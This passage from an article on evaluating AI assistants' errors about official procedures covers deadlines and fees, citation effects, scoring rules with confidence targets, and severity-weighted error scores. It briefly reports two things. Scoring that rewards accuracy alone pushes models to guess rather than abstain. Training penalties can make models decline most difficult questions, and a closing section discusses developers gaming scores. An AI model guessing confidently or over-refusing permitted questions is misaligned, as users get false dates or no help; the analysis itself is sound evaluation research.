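which means that every amount in the answer also appears in the record. If one does not, the system discards the answer and shows the template.

When Cruz Degante planted false amounts in 40 answers, the check caught all of them, and it passed all 40 clean answers. Two analysts who had not worked on the software found no invented amounts in the 40 answers the model had written for real users. With so few answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The check never triggered on the real queries, so they do not show how much it added to the other precautions.

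An answer can pass the check and still be wrong. The model could swap two fees from the same record, or the system could fetch the record for a similar procedure, which happened in 2 of 40 answers in one audit. The record could also be out of date. The check can't detect a missing document either, because it examines only the amounts in the answer.

Deadlines are harder to check than fees. Suppose an assistant had found Arizona's temporary law but still answered "five business days". A check for matching numbers would pass this answer, because the law contains the number five. A check for the words "business day" would pass it too, because the same section sets a limit of three business days for elections without a federal office. The correct answer, "Sunday 8 November", would fail because the law doesn't contain that date.

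A better method would store each time limit as a record and calculate the date with ordinary code. For Arizona elections that include a federal office, the records might look like this.

| | Temporary rule | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Elections covered | 2024 to 2026 | From 2027 |
| Count from | The day after the election | The day after the election |
| Length | 5 days | 5 days |
| Kind of day | Calendar | Business |
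| Source | House Bill 2785, section 22 | Section 16-550 |

The code would use the election date to choose the right column and count the days without error. The language model would only have to work out which procedure the person meant and put the result into words. An official would still have to write the records and notice every new exception, which is feasible for an agency with a thousand procedures of its own but much less so for a general assistant that people use in every country.

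The system also has to identify the right procedure, and asking the user can drive some people away. In Tlaxcala, the system asked 30 people to choose between procedures. All 14 who replied reached the right one, but 16 did not reply. Some of those 16 may have found what they needed in the list of options, but some probably gave up. An assistant that asked the carer "Which benefit, and where do you live?" would prevent a misapplied deadline but might lose a few people who wanted a quick answer.

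### Dates, places and links

A simpler remedy is for the assistant to state which case its answer covers. "In England, for Carer's Allowance, under the rules in force in March 2026" takes one line, and a carer in Glasgow would see at once that the answer did not apply to them. This works best against misapplied rules, because people know where they live and usually know which benefit they claim.

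Looking up sources works less well against outdated rules. Many pages show when someone last edited or checked them, which is not the same as the period in which the rule applies. Bureauify's note was dated June 2026, but the deadline below it was wrong for that year. A useful date would have to come from the rule itself, such as "for elections from 2024 to 2026", and the model can give that date only if it has found the right law.

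Assistants can also link to the official page, as GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot in the British government's app, does. The Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, reports in its announcement *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that people in its research valued the direct links. In the weeks after a quiet release in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

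The government keeps updating the guidance behind GOV.UK Chat, which avoids the main weakness of the Icelandic archive. The links should help most when the guidance is right but the model misstates it, because a reader who opens the page can see the difference. Readers can't use them to find a rule that is missing from the page. The links also help only people who open them, a minority in most studies of browsing.

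A link also has to lead to a page that supports the answer. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, in which eight AI search tools cited news sources wrongly in most tests. They add that citations have since improved but remain imperfect even in the best systems.

### Whether a citation makes a wrong date more believable

In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, sources made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. But those sources were generally accurate, so anyone who read them could find evidence against a wrong answer.

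An outdated official page could reinforce an error. A voter who followed a link from "five business days" to Arizona's permanent rule would find the same words on the legislature's website, and could be more confident in the wrong date than a voter who never clicked.

The kind of source cited is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the election test, government websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. In CIVI, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy but cited government websites less often than GPT-5.4-mini, which came seventh. A complete lack of citations is a more useful signal. Only a third of the election answers without citations were accurate and complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were, probably because the model had not searched.

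None of these studies tested whether a citation makes people believe a wrong deadline. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same wrong date, with no link for one group, a link to a page that contradicts it for another, and a link to an outdated official page that agrees with it for a third. They would record how sure people were before and after opening the page, and when they planned to act. If the third group were the most confident and planned to act the latest, advice to "check the official source" would also need to tell people to ring the office when the deadline is close.

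## How evaluations count errors now

Developers use test scores to choose training methods and decide which model to release, so a test's scoring rule affects how assistants behave. Under most current rules, a wrong deadline counts the same as any other wrong answer.

Suppose the carer in Leeds asks three assistants how to challenge the refusal, and the real deadline is 1 April. The first writes twenty true sentences and one false sentence, which gives the deadline as 2 April. The second also writes twenty true sentences, one of which gives the right date, and one that is false, which credits the rule to an imaginary "Carers' Appeals Act". The third replies "I don't know". Only the first answer could lead the carer to act too late. The table shows what each would score under three common rules.

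| Scoring rule | Deadline a day late | Right deadline, imaginary Act | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (is the deadline right?) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision (share of sentences that are true) | 95% | 95% | No score |
| Penalty of 3 points for a wrong deadline | −3 | 1 | 0 |

### Accuracy

Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point and any other response earns none. A wrong date scores the same as "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right will score better on average if it guesses.

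Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

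How often GPT-5-mini declined to answer depended on its instructions. When they stated that declining would earn no points, it declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 76.7% wrong, almost the same as o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which an AI judge marks replies to real users' requests out of ten. The judge's instructions are to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has flaws such as factual errors. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-looking answer with an invented deadline.

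### One false date among twenty true sentences

Accuracy works best for short answers. For longer ones, evaluators often use precision, the share of claims that are true. As with F1@K in the CitizenQuery-UK test, enough true sentences can hide a false date. The answer with the late deadline scores

20/21 ≈ 95%

A shorter answer with three true claims, including the right deadline, and a wrong founding year for the DWP would score only 75%.

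*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs of a chatbot for consumer complaints in India, using simulated conversations in which a language model played the customer. In the best design, 96% of the text was free of hallucination by the researchers' measure, yet 47% of the conversations contained at least one hallucination. In the basic design, 94% of the text was free of hallucination and 60% of the conversations contained at least one. A difference of about two percentage points in hallucination-free text thus corresponded to a difference of 13 points in the share of conversations with an error.

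Counting conversations with any error avoids this dilution, but it treats a trivial slip the same as a false deadline. Anaokar and colleagues therefore had a model rate each suspected error from 1 to 5 and counted only those rated 4 or higher. In one conversation, the model gave a 5 to unsupported phone numbers for a consumer commission and a 1 to a polite offer of further help. Rating errors this way suits procedural facts, because someone might ring the wrong number. However, human reviewers rejected nearly half of the errors the software reported in a separate set of conversations, so the 47% may be too high.

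### Confidence targets

A test can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose adding an explicit confidence target to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the target. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

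*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

The same incentive can take other forms. A test can give *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their later experiments because it is easier to explain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version. With a target of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

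The two forms rank models identically when every question has the same target, but they can rank them differently when a test averages questions with different targets. In the original form, one wrong answer at a 90% target cancels nine right answers, whatever their targets. In the rescaled form, that wrong answer loses 0.9 points, less than the total earned by two right answers at a 50% target. An evaluator who sets higher targets for deadlines than for trivia would therefore need to choose between the forms carefully.

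Models respond to stated penalties for wrong answers, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with several different penalties. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, the score they would have received for declining every question. They might do better on less obscure questions.

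### Tests that penalise wrong answers

A few tests already take points off. Anthropic reports a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the same values for 6,000 questions in fields that include law, business and health. Their index is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* incorrect, *p* partially correct and *a* abstentions. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

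When the index launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus was accurate on 36% of questions but came first, with an index of 4.8, because it made fewer errors. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Evaluators therefore need to report how often a model answers as well as its index, since an assistant that never gives a date is of little use to a carer.

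*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%, but does not tell the products about the penalty. This shows how they behave as sold, whereas stating the target shows whether a model can adjust its caution when asked. Testing without a stated target is closer to the carer's experience, because hardly anyone who asks about a deadline adds "answer only if you are 80% sure".

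None of these penalties depends on what the wrong answer was about. In AA-Omniscience, a wrong filing deadline would receive the same penalty as a wrong figure for the heat content of coal coke, the subject of one of its questions.

Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that giving a false capacity limit for a lift is worse than making up what an acronym stands for, especially if the limit is too high. In 2025 they wrote that penalties might ideally reflect likely real-world harm, but that this was impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They prefer explicit targets, even somewhat arbitrary ones, so that developers know the rules and can't complain that the penalties are unfair.

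That argument against harm-based penalties is good for a test of general knowledge but weaker for official procedures, because there the evaluator can specify who is asking and what they stand to lose. The next section proposes weights on that basis. A confidence target alone would still not be enough, because it fixes the penalty before the model answers, so a deadline that is a day too early is penalized as much as one that is a day too late.

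### ERRORQUAKE

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores how bad each error is. An AI model wrote 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law and finance, and 21 models with downloadable weights answered them. Two AI judges chosen from a pool scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in half-point steps.

Wang summarises the scores with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

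log<sub>10</sub> *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*

Here *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, *a* reflects the total number of errors, and *b* measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Errors of severity 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or more if *b* is 1, and about a third as common if *b* is 0.5. A low *b* is therefore supposed to identify a model whose mistakes are more often severe.

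In the main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. By Wang's own counts, both models made about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, and Ministral made more errors of severity 2.5 or more (18,291 versus 11,028). These counts do not support the inference from the models' values of *b* (0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral) that DeepSeek's errors were much worse.

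The values of *b* are misleading because Wang's software sets a separate minimum severity for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's *b* covers all its errors, while Ministral's covers only those of severity 2.5 or more. When Wang measured Ministral from severity 0.5 upwards on a smaller set of questions, its *b* fell to 0.534, below DeepSeek's.

Models with nearly equal error rates can apparently make different numbers of severe errors, if the judges' scores are right. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B had error rates of 58.9% and 59.2%, but Mistral made 7,574 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions and Qwen made 3,252. Each model was tested on about 4,000 questions, so these rates represent roughly 30 errors for Mistral and 13 for Qwen.

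### Fifteen models and 210 pairs

Wang's main result is that 85 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of *b* when people scored the answers. It takes 21 models to form 210 pairs, but the three human raters scored answers from only 15, which form 105 pairs. They scored 519 answers in all, about 35 per model, which is far too few for a reliable *b*.

Wang also refers to human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix cited for them contains only results from AI judges. The values of *b* for DeepSeek and Ministral also match the AI judges' results. The human ratings therefore do not support the figure of 85. The AI judges' scores give a count of 31, and other ways of combining the two judges' scores give counts from 7 to 58.

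The AI judges did not agree well. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, individual AI judges scored 0.37 and individual human raters 0.66. Averaging ratings raised these figures to 0.55 for two AI judges and 0.85 for three human raters. A human rater checked 340 answers that the AI judges had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports the failures. In one check, Wang merged the nine levels of the scale into fewer and ranked the models by *b* again. To pass, the new ranking had to have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the old one, but with five levels the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that evaluators must use all nine levels, although a human rater in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six.

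Another check used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only 4 of the 21 models. Evaluators therefore should not use *b* to choose an assistant, but it is still sensible to report the number of severe errors alongside the error rate.

### Severe falsehoods and severe consequences

The scale partly measures how false an answer is and partly how much it would mislead someone, a more basic problem that better judges would not solve. The severity of a falsehood is how far a statement departs from the truth or how much of it is made up, while the severity of its consequence depends on what happens to a person who acts on it.

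On Wang's scale, a wrong claim that is central to the question scores 2.5, a small fabrication presented with confidence scores 3.5, and an answer with an invented statute can score 4. The carer's late deadline would therefore probably score 2.5 at most, and the answer with the imaginary Act at least 3.5, although only the late deadline endangers the challenge. A judge who saw "2 April" as a small slip might score the deadline even lower. Wang's description for 0.5 does account for direction, since it includes a date that is off by one only if the error is "in an irrelevant direction". To apply that condition, a judge has to know that a late deadline is worse than an early one.

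The two kinds of severity often occur together, as when an assistant invents both a time limit and a certificate. But a small error can have a severe consequence, as it did for Keith Bowles, whose judge was wrong by only three days. The consequence also depends on the reader. A carer might ignore the imaginary Act, but a lawyer who cited it in court could be fined.

The same caution applies to Wang's finding about the causes of severe errors. Human raters classified 39% of the errors scored between 2 and 4 as fabrications, and none of the errors scored 0.5 or 1. The scale makes this pattern likely, because its top two levels are defined as fabrication.

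### Weights from a formula

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, calculate weights without asking anyone to judge harm. Their software builds a network of scientific concepts from published papers, and an AI judge gives each claim 0 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if it cannot be verified and 1 if the evidence refutes it. The weight of a claim about a concept in the network is

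1 + log(1 + number of links to other concepts)

so an error about a protein that appears in many reactions counts for more than one about an obscure protein. The reasoning is that later steps in an argument are more likely to depend on a well-connected concept.

This would work badly for deadlines. In a similar network of benefit rules, the deadline for Carer's Allowance might link only to that benefit, while the DWP might have a hundred links. With natural logarithms, the weights would be 1.7 and 5.6, so a mistake about the DWP's history would count more than three times as much as a wrong deadline.

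Even in science, a concept's link count is an uncertain guide to the severity of an error. Feng and colleagues found that correcting an error seldom fixed the final answer when the concept was rare, but did so more often when it was well connected. They conclude that sparsely connected concepts dominate the severity of failures, which fits poorly with a formula that gives those concepts less weight.

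### Weights from translators and doctors

The translation industry has long weighted errors by severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework, reviewers mark each error as minor, major or critical, which commonly carry 1, 5 and 25 penalty points. A critical error makes the text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. A reviewer could therefore give 25 points to a wrong hearing date in a translated summons and 1 point to a clumsy phrase.

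MQM has default weights, but whoever commissions an evaluation can choose their own. Reviewers often disagree about which words are wrong and how serious an error is, so evaluators usually need many marked passages to compare two translation systems reliably.

Doctors set the weights in HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and it agreed with physicians on this about as well as they agreed with one another. That comparison did not test whether a second physician would have given a criterion the same number of points. Because the points are added together, enough useful statements can offset a dangerous one, much as true sentences reduce the effect of a false date on a score.

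NOHARM, another medical test from 2025, measures harm more directly. Specialists rated possible actions in 100 real cases by how much each would help or harm the patient. About three quarters of the models' errors were harmful omissions, which a count of false statements would miss.

### Believability and harm in a disaster

The closest match to the formula for expected harm comes from research on rumours. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 false claims from Reddit posts about two 2024 hurricanes and the 2025 California wildfires. Three trained annotators rated each claim low or high on believability and, separately, on harmfulness. For harmfulness, they had to assume that people already believed the claim.

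One of the claims was that $750 in aid from FEMA, the US disaster agency, was a loan. This false procedural fact could stop survivors from applying for money they need. A claim that a hurricane had flooded Disney World was believable but mostly harmless. A claim that the storm had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park would be harmful if people believed it, but few would.

In the formula for expected harm, believability corresponds to *b*, the chance that a reader believes a statement without checking it. Harmfulness combines the other three quantities. Rating believability and harmfulness separately prevents a rater from marking an outrageous claim as severe just because it is obviously false.

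Yao and colleagues wrote the rating rules, and the three annotators decided each label by majority vote. The annotators agreed fairly well on both questions. Their Fleiss' kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.71 for believability and 0.76 for harmfulness on the hurricane claims, and 0.66 and 0.62 on the wildfire claims. These figures are not directly comparable with Wang's, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among nine.

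AI judges' agreement with these ratings varied by model and question. With examples of human ratings in its instructions, GPT-5.1 matched the annotators' majority on 91% of claims for believability and 72% for harmfulness. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, matched it on 72% for believability and 76% for harmfulness. A test that used either model to grade harm would therefore differ from the majority human rating on about a quarter of the claims.

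The scheme would also need finer categories for official procedures. Its rules treat a claim as believable if it resembles ordinary news or official announcements, so nearly every invented deadline would count as believable. It has only two levels of harm, too few to separate the loss of a month's benefit from the loss of a home. The ratings also record only what three people expected to happen. Nobody followed the survivors who read that the FEMA money was a loan to see how many failed to apply.

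## Weighting errors by how actionable they are

An evaluator can weight each possible error by the loss it is likely to cause, so that the score reflects missed deadlines. The scheme described here is an untested proposal. Its weights, probabilities and sums of money are invented for illustration unless they come from a named study.

### The weight of an error

The weight is the expected loss when one reader receives the error:

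*w* = *b* × *a* × *L* × *s*

The first three terms come from the formula for expected harm: *b* for belief without checking, *a* for acting on that belief and *L* for the loss. The last term, *s*, is the irreversible share of that loss. It replaces *u*, the chance that nobody notices the mistake in time, because even people who notice too late may get an extension or a refund.

Suppose the carer in Leeds could win £1,000 by challenging the refusal, and an assistant makes one of three errors.

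| Error | *b* | *a* | *L* | *s* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as ten weeks | 0.6 | 0.9 | £400 | 0.7 | £151 |
| Gives the limit as two weeks | 0.6 | 0.9 | £50 | 0.7 | £19 |
| Credits the rule to an imaginary Act | 0.8 | 0.05 | £10 | 0.5 | £0.20 |

The first two rows differ only in *L*, which depends on the direction of the error. If 40% of the people who rely on the ten-week limit wait more than a month, the average loss is £400. Most people who rely on the two-week limit just hurry. If 5% of them first ask after two weeks have passed and so give up, the average loss is £50.

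Engineers who predict when aircraft engines will wear out already penalize overestimates more than underestimates. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) explains that overestimating an engine's remaining life could lead to a failure in flight, while underestimating it only wastes a usable part. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) gives a scoring rule in which an error of *d* adds e<sup>*d*/10</sup> − 1 to the score if the estimate is too high and e<sup>|*d*|/13</sup> − 1 if it is too low. An estimate 20 units too high therefore adds 6.4 points, and one 20 units too low adds 3.7.

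A smooth curve suits engines, which wear out gradually, better than it suits deadlines, where the whole loss can come on a single day. For other procedural facts, such as income limits, experts would have to mark whether an error that is too high or too low does more harm.

### Estimating the four terms

Researchers could estimate *a* by showing people an answer and recording what they do next. This value is below 1 even for good advice. For *First, do NOHARM*, the study behind the NOHARM medical test, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them.

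The studies of clicks and reliance give a rough starting point for *b*, though none followed people with a real deadline. Evaluators could calculate *L* by multiplying published benefit rates, fees and penalties by the chance that the claim would have succeeded. For *s*, tribunals and agencies could report how many late requests they accept.

A weight of £151 looks much more precise than it is, because the four estimates multiplied to produce it would be rough, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the weight could be wrong by a factor of 16. Even if the four mistakes were independent and partly cancelled out, the weight would typically be wrong by a factor of four.

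Coarse classes avoid that false precision. Welfare advisers, court staff or consumer lawyers could sort errors into three:

- Heavy (20 points): someone who relies on the error could lose a right, an income or a home, and probably could not get it back.
- Medium (5 points): the loss is smaller or less likely, or people can usually recover it with some effort.
- Light (1 point): the error wastes a little time or has no practical effect.

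The ten-week limit would get a heavy weight, the two-week limit a medium weight and the imaginary Act a light weight. The heavy and light weights are far enough apart that an estimate wrong by a factor of four would not reverse their order.

Work in other fields suggests that experts can agree on broad classes. Wu and colleagues had three doctors rate each possible action from 1 to 9. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. They counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Yao and colleagues chose two levels of harm for their disaster rumours, partly so that annotators would not have to judge the exact size of the consequences subjectively.

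Counting severe errors needs only one dividing line on the severity scale, and Wang's results for ERRORQUAKE include 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of severe errors, though the scores came from AI judges that often disagreed. Merging the scale's levels changed the ranking of models, which seems to count against coarse classes. But that ranking used the slope *b* of the severity curve, which is sensitive to how errors spread across the levels.

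### Costs from comparisons

The closest existing scheme is *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gives each of 15,000 test questions its own exact penalty for a wrong answer. AI judges compared four questions at a time and chose which would have the greatest consequences, and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer. A statistical model then converted these choices into penalties, with a median of 2 points and a maximum of 104.7.

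To check the AI judges' ranking, 25 postgraduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also agreed within groups of similar questions, so the judges were doing more than ranking medical questions above trivia.

These penalties would not be enough to score deadline errors. Each question has only one penalty, so a date that is too early loses as many points as one that is too late. The judges also had to assume that the reader relied on the answer, so the penalties leave out *a* and *b*. The method of comparison could still help, because an adviser may find it easier to pick the worst of four errors than to put a number on each. Evaluators could then divide the ranking into classes.

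### Two models with ten errors each

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A wrong answer to any of 10 heavy questions costs 20 points, and a wrong answer to any of the other 90 costs 1 point. The total weight is

10 × 20 + 90 × 1 = 290

Model A gets ten light questions wrong. Model B gets five heavy and five light questions wrong. Both have an ordinary error rate of 10%, but their weighted error rates are very different:

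Model A: 10/290 ≈ 3.4%

Model B: (5 × 20 + 5 × 1)/290 = 105/290 ≈ 36.2%

Model B's weighted figure is 36% of what a model would score by getting every question wrong, so it should not be read as the share of users Model B misleads.

The two rates differ so much only because Model B's errors include so many with high weights. When errors are spread evenly, weighting makes little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a test on building rules with weights of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general items. Weighting changed the error rate by about 4%, out of a possible change of at most about 17%. In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the difference could have been due to chance.

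### The cost in precision

Weighting makes a score less reliable, because a few questions decide most of it. In the example, one more heavy error raises the weighted error rate by 6.9 percentage points, while one more light error raises it by 0.3. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

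For the 100 questions, this is

290² / (10 × 20² + 90 × 1²) = 84,100 / 4,090 ≈ 21

With weights, the evaluator's 100 questions give about as much precision as 21 unweighted ones. If a model's true error rate is 10% on both kinds of question, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points without weights and 13 with them. A low error score can also be luck. A model that gets a fifth of all heavily weighted questions wrong has an 11% chance of making no mistakes on ten of them.

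The remedy is to include more heavy questions. But this would also increase their share of the total and so change what the score measures. The evaluator can prevent that by calculating a separate error rate for each class and combining the two in fixed proportions. In the original test, heavy questions account for 200 of the 290 points, or 69%, and light ones for the other 31%. The table keeps those proportions and changes only the number of questions in each class.

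| Heavy questions | Light questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 21 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 |
| 50 | 50 | 87 |
| 69 | 31 | 100 |

The test is most precise when each class's share of the questions matches its share of the weight, provided the two classes have similar error rates. The first heavy questions added improve precision the most, so a test with 50 is nearly as precise as one with 69. Heavy questions also take more work to write, since an expert has to confirm each rule and update it when the law changes.

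### Missing steps

A weighted test has to count omissions, or the answer that leaves out the reconsideration would pass. For each question, experts would list what a complete answer must include and assign each missing item to a class. Leaving out the reconsideration would be a heavy error, because the carer could lose the challenge just as surely as if the answer had given a ten-week limit. A missing detail such as the office's opening hours would usually be a light error.

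In the NOHARM test, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Some of these may have been harmless, because the marking software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A checklist for marking answers about official procedures should therefore be short and contain only items that a reader could not be expected to infer.

Each answer would lose points only for its worst error, since the carer can lose the same right only once. True sentences would not earn those points back.

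### When a model should answer

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question, and the question's weight can set that target. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a light question with a penalty of 1, and 20/21, or about 95%, for a heavy one with a penalty of 20.

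A zero for abstaining assumes that abstaining does no harm. But a carer who asks on 25 March and gets only "I can't help with that" may put the letter aside and miss the 1 April deadline. Lei and colleagues subtract points for refusing a question that has an answer, because the person then has to look for help elsewhere. If an unhelpful refusal costs *C* points, answering pays when

*p* > (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*)

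With *L* at 20 and *C* at 5, the threshold falls from 95% to 71%.

The right value of *C* depends on what the carer would do without the assistant. If the refusal letter gives the deadline and the carer would read it, the assistant's refusal to answer does almost no harm. If the carer would otherwise do nothing, it does as much harm as a wrong date. *C* is then 20 and the threshold is zero, so any answer with a chance of being right is better than none. In a similar comparison by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with at most 24.6% for any AI system in their main analysis.

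An assistant can avoid most of this dilemma by sending the person to the right office. The proposed points for the carer's question are below.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the right deadline and both stages | 1 |
| "I'm not sure of the time limit, and it may be short. Ring the DWP today on the number on your letter." | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | −5 |
| Gives the limit as two weeks | −5 |
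| Gives the limit as ten weeks, or leaves out the reconsideration | −20 |

A referral should score zero only if it names an office that can settle the question and warns that time may be short. "Consult a professional" does neither, so it should score the same as a bare refusal. A referral to a wrong phone number or a closed office gives the reader a false procedural fact and should lose points for it. An assistant that gives a wrong date and then adds "please check with the DWP" should still lose the full 20 points, because many readers will not check.

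### Whether models respond to penalties

Stating the penalties in a test may not be enough to make models cautious. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models and told them how confident they had to be before answering. When the required confidence was 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

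Larger models have a similar weakness. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that frequent abstention would have been the best strategy. Lei and colleagues asked four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. One improved considerably, but a plain reminder that they could refuse worked better for the other three.

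A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, with software that estimates the chance that each answer is right and blocks those below the target. In Moon's experiment, this method let through answers to 46% of questions at a target of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. When Moon calibrated the software on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% target than declining every question. Developers would therefore have to calibrate it on questions about procedures. At a target of 95%, few answers from memory would get through, so an assistant would usually have to look up the rule to reach the target.

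### Are the weights too subjective?

Counting a missed appeal as 20 points instead of 5 or 50 is partly a judgment. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. They chose those weights because small changes to them had little effect on the ranking of models. That makes the ranking dependable, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Weighting all errors equally is also a choice, because it treats a lost appeal and a misnamed Act as equally bad. The practical answer is to publish the weights with reasons and show the results under several sets of weights. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of AI systems that handle phone calls, does some of this. It publishes five weights, from 10 for life safety to 1 for poor service, and gives a reason for each of the 18 items whose weight its researchers set by hand.

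Reporting results under several weightings shows which conclusions depend on the choice of weights. In the next table, Model C's only errors are on two heavy questions. The columns show the error rates when a heavy question counts 1, 5, 20 or 50 times as much as a light one.

| Model | Errors | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 light | 10% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| B | 5 heavy, 5 light | 10% | 21.4% | 36.2% | 43.2% |
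| C | 2 heavy | 2% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 16.9% |

Model A beats Model B whenever heavy questions count for more than light ones, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on that result. The choice between A and C does depend on the exact weight, since C is better if a heavy error is less than five times as bad as a light one, and A is better if it is more. An evaluator should report that threshold instead of calling either model better overall.

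In real tests, rankings have often changed less than this. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical problems. Giving its four levels of urgency equal weight moved no model more than three places, and the best and worst models stayed the same. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compares ways of deciding which answers about medical images to trust. Their order was nearly the same with equal weights, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, and with weights of 1, 3 and 9. But on one set of images, the steepest weights roughly halved the number of questions each method could answer within the permitted error rate. Weighted scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for stating how dangerous any one of them is.

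The penalty for refusing needs the same treatment. Lei and colleagues' ranking of 20 models stayed nearly the same when that penalty was between 0.5 and 4 points, but changed substantially at 16 points or more.

### Would developers game the score?

A developer could avoid heavy penalties by making an assistant decline every difficult question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes how penalties in training can have this effect. In one of its examples, wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 7.8% while abstentions rose from 0% to 70.3%, so right answers apparently fell from about 52% to 22%. In another example, however, right answers rose to 42.2% while wrong answers fell from 93.8% to 9.4%.

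Penalizing unhelpful refusals reduces the incentive to decline. Evaluators should also report what share of the heavily weighted questions each model answered, since a model could get an error score of zero by referring everyone to an office.

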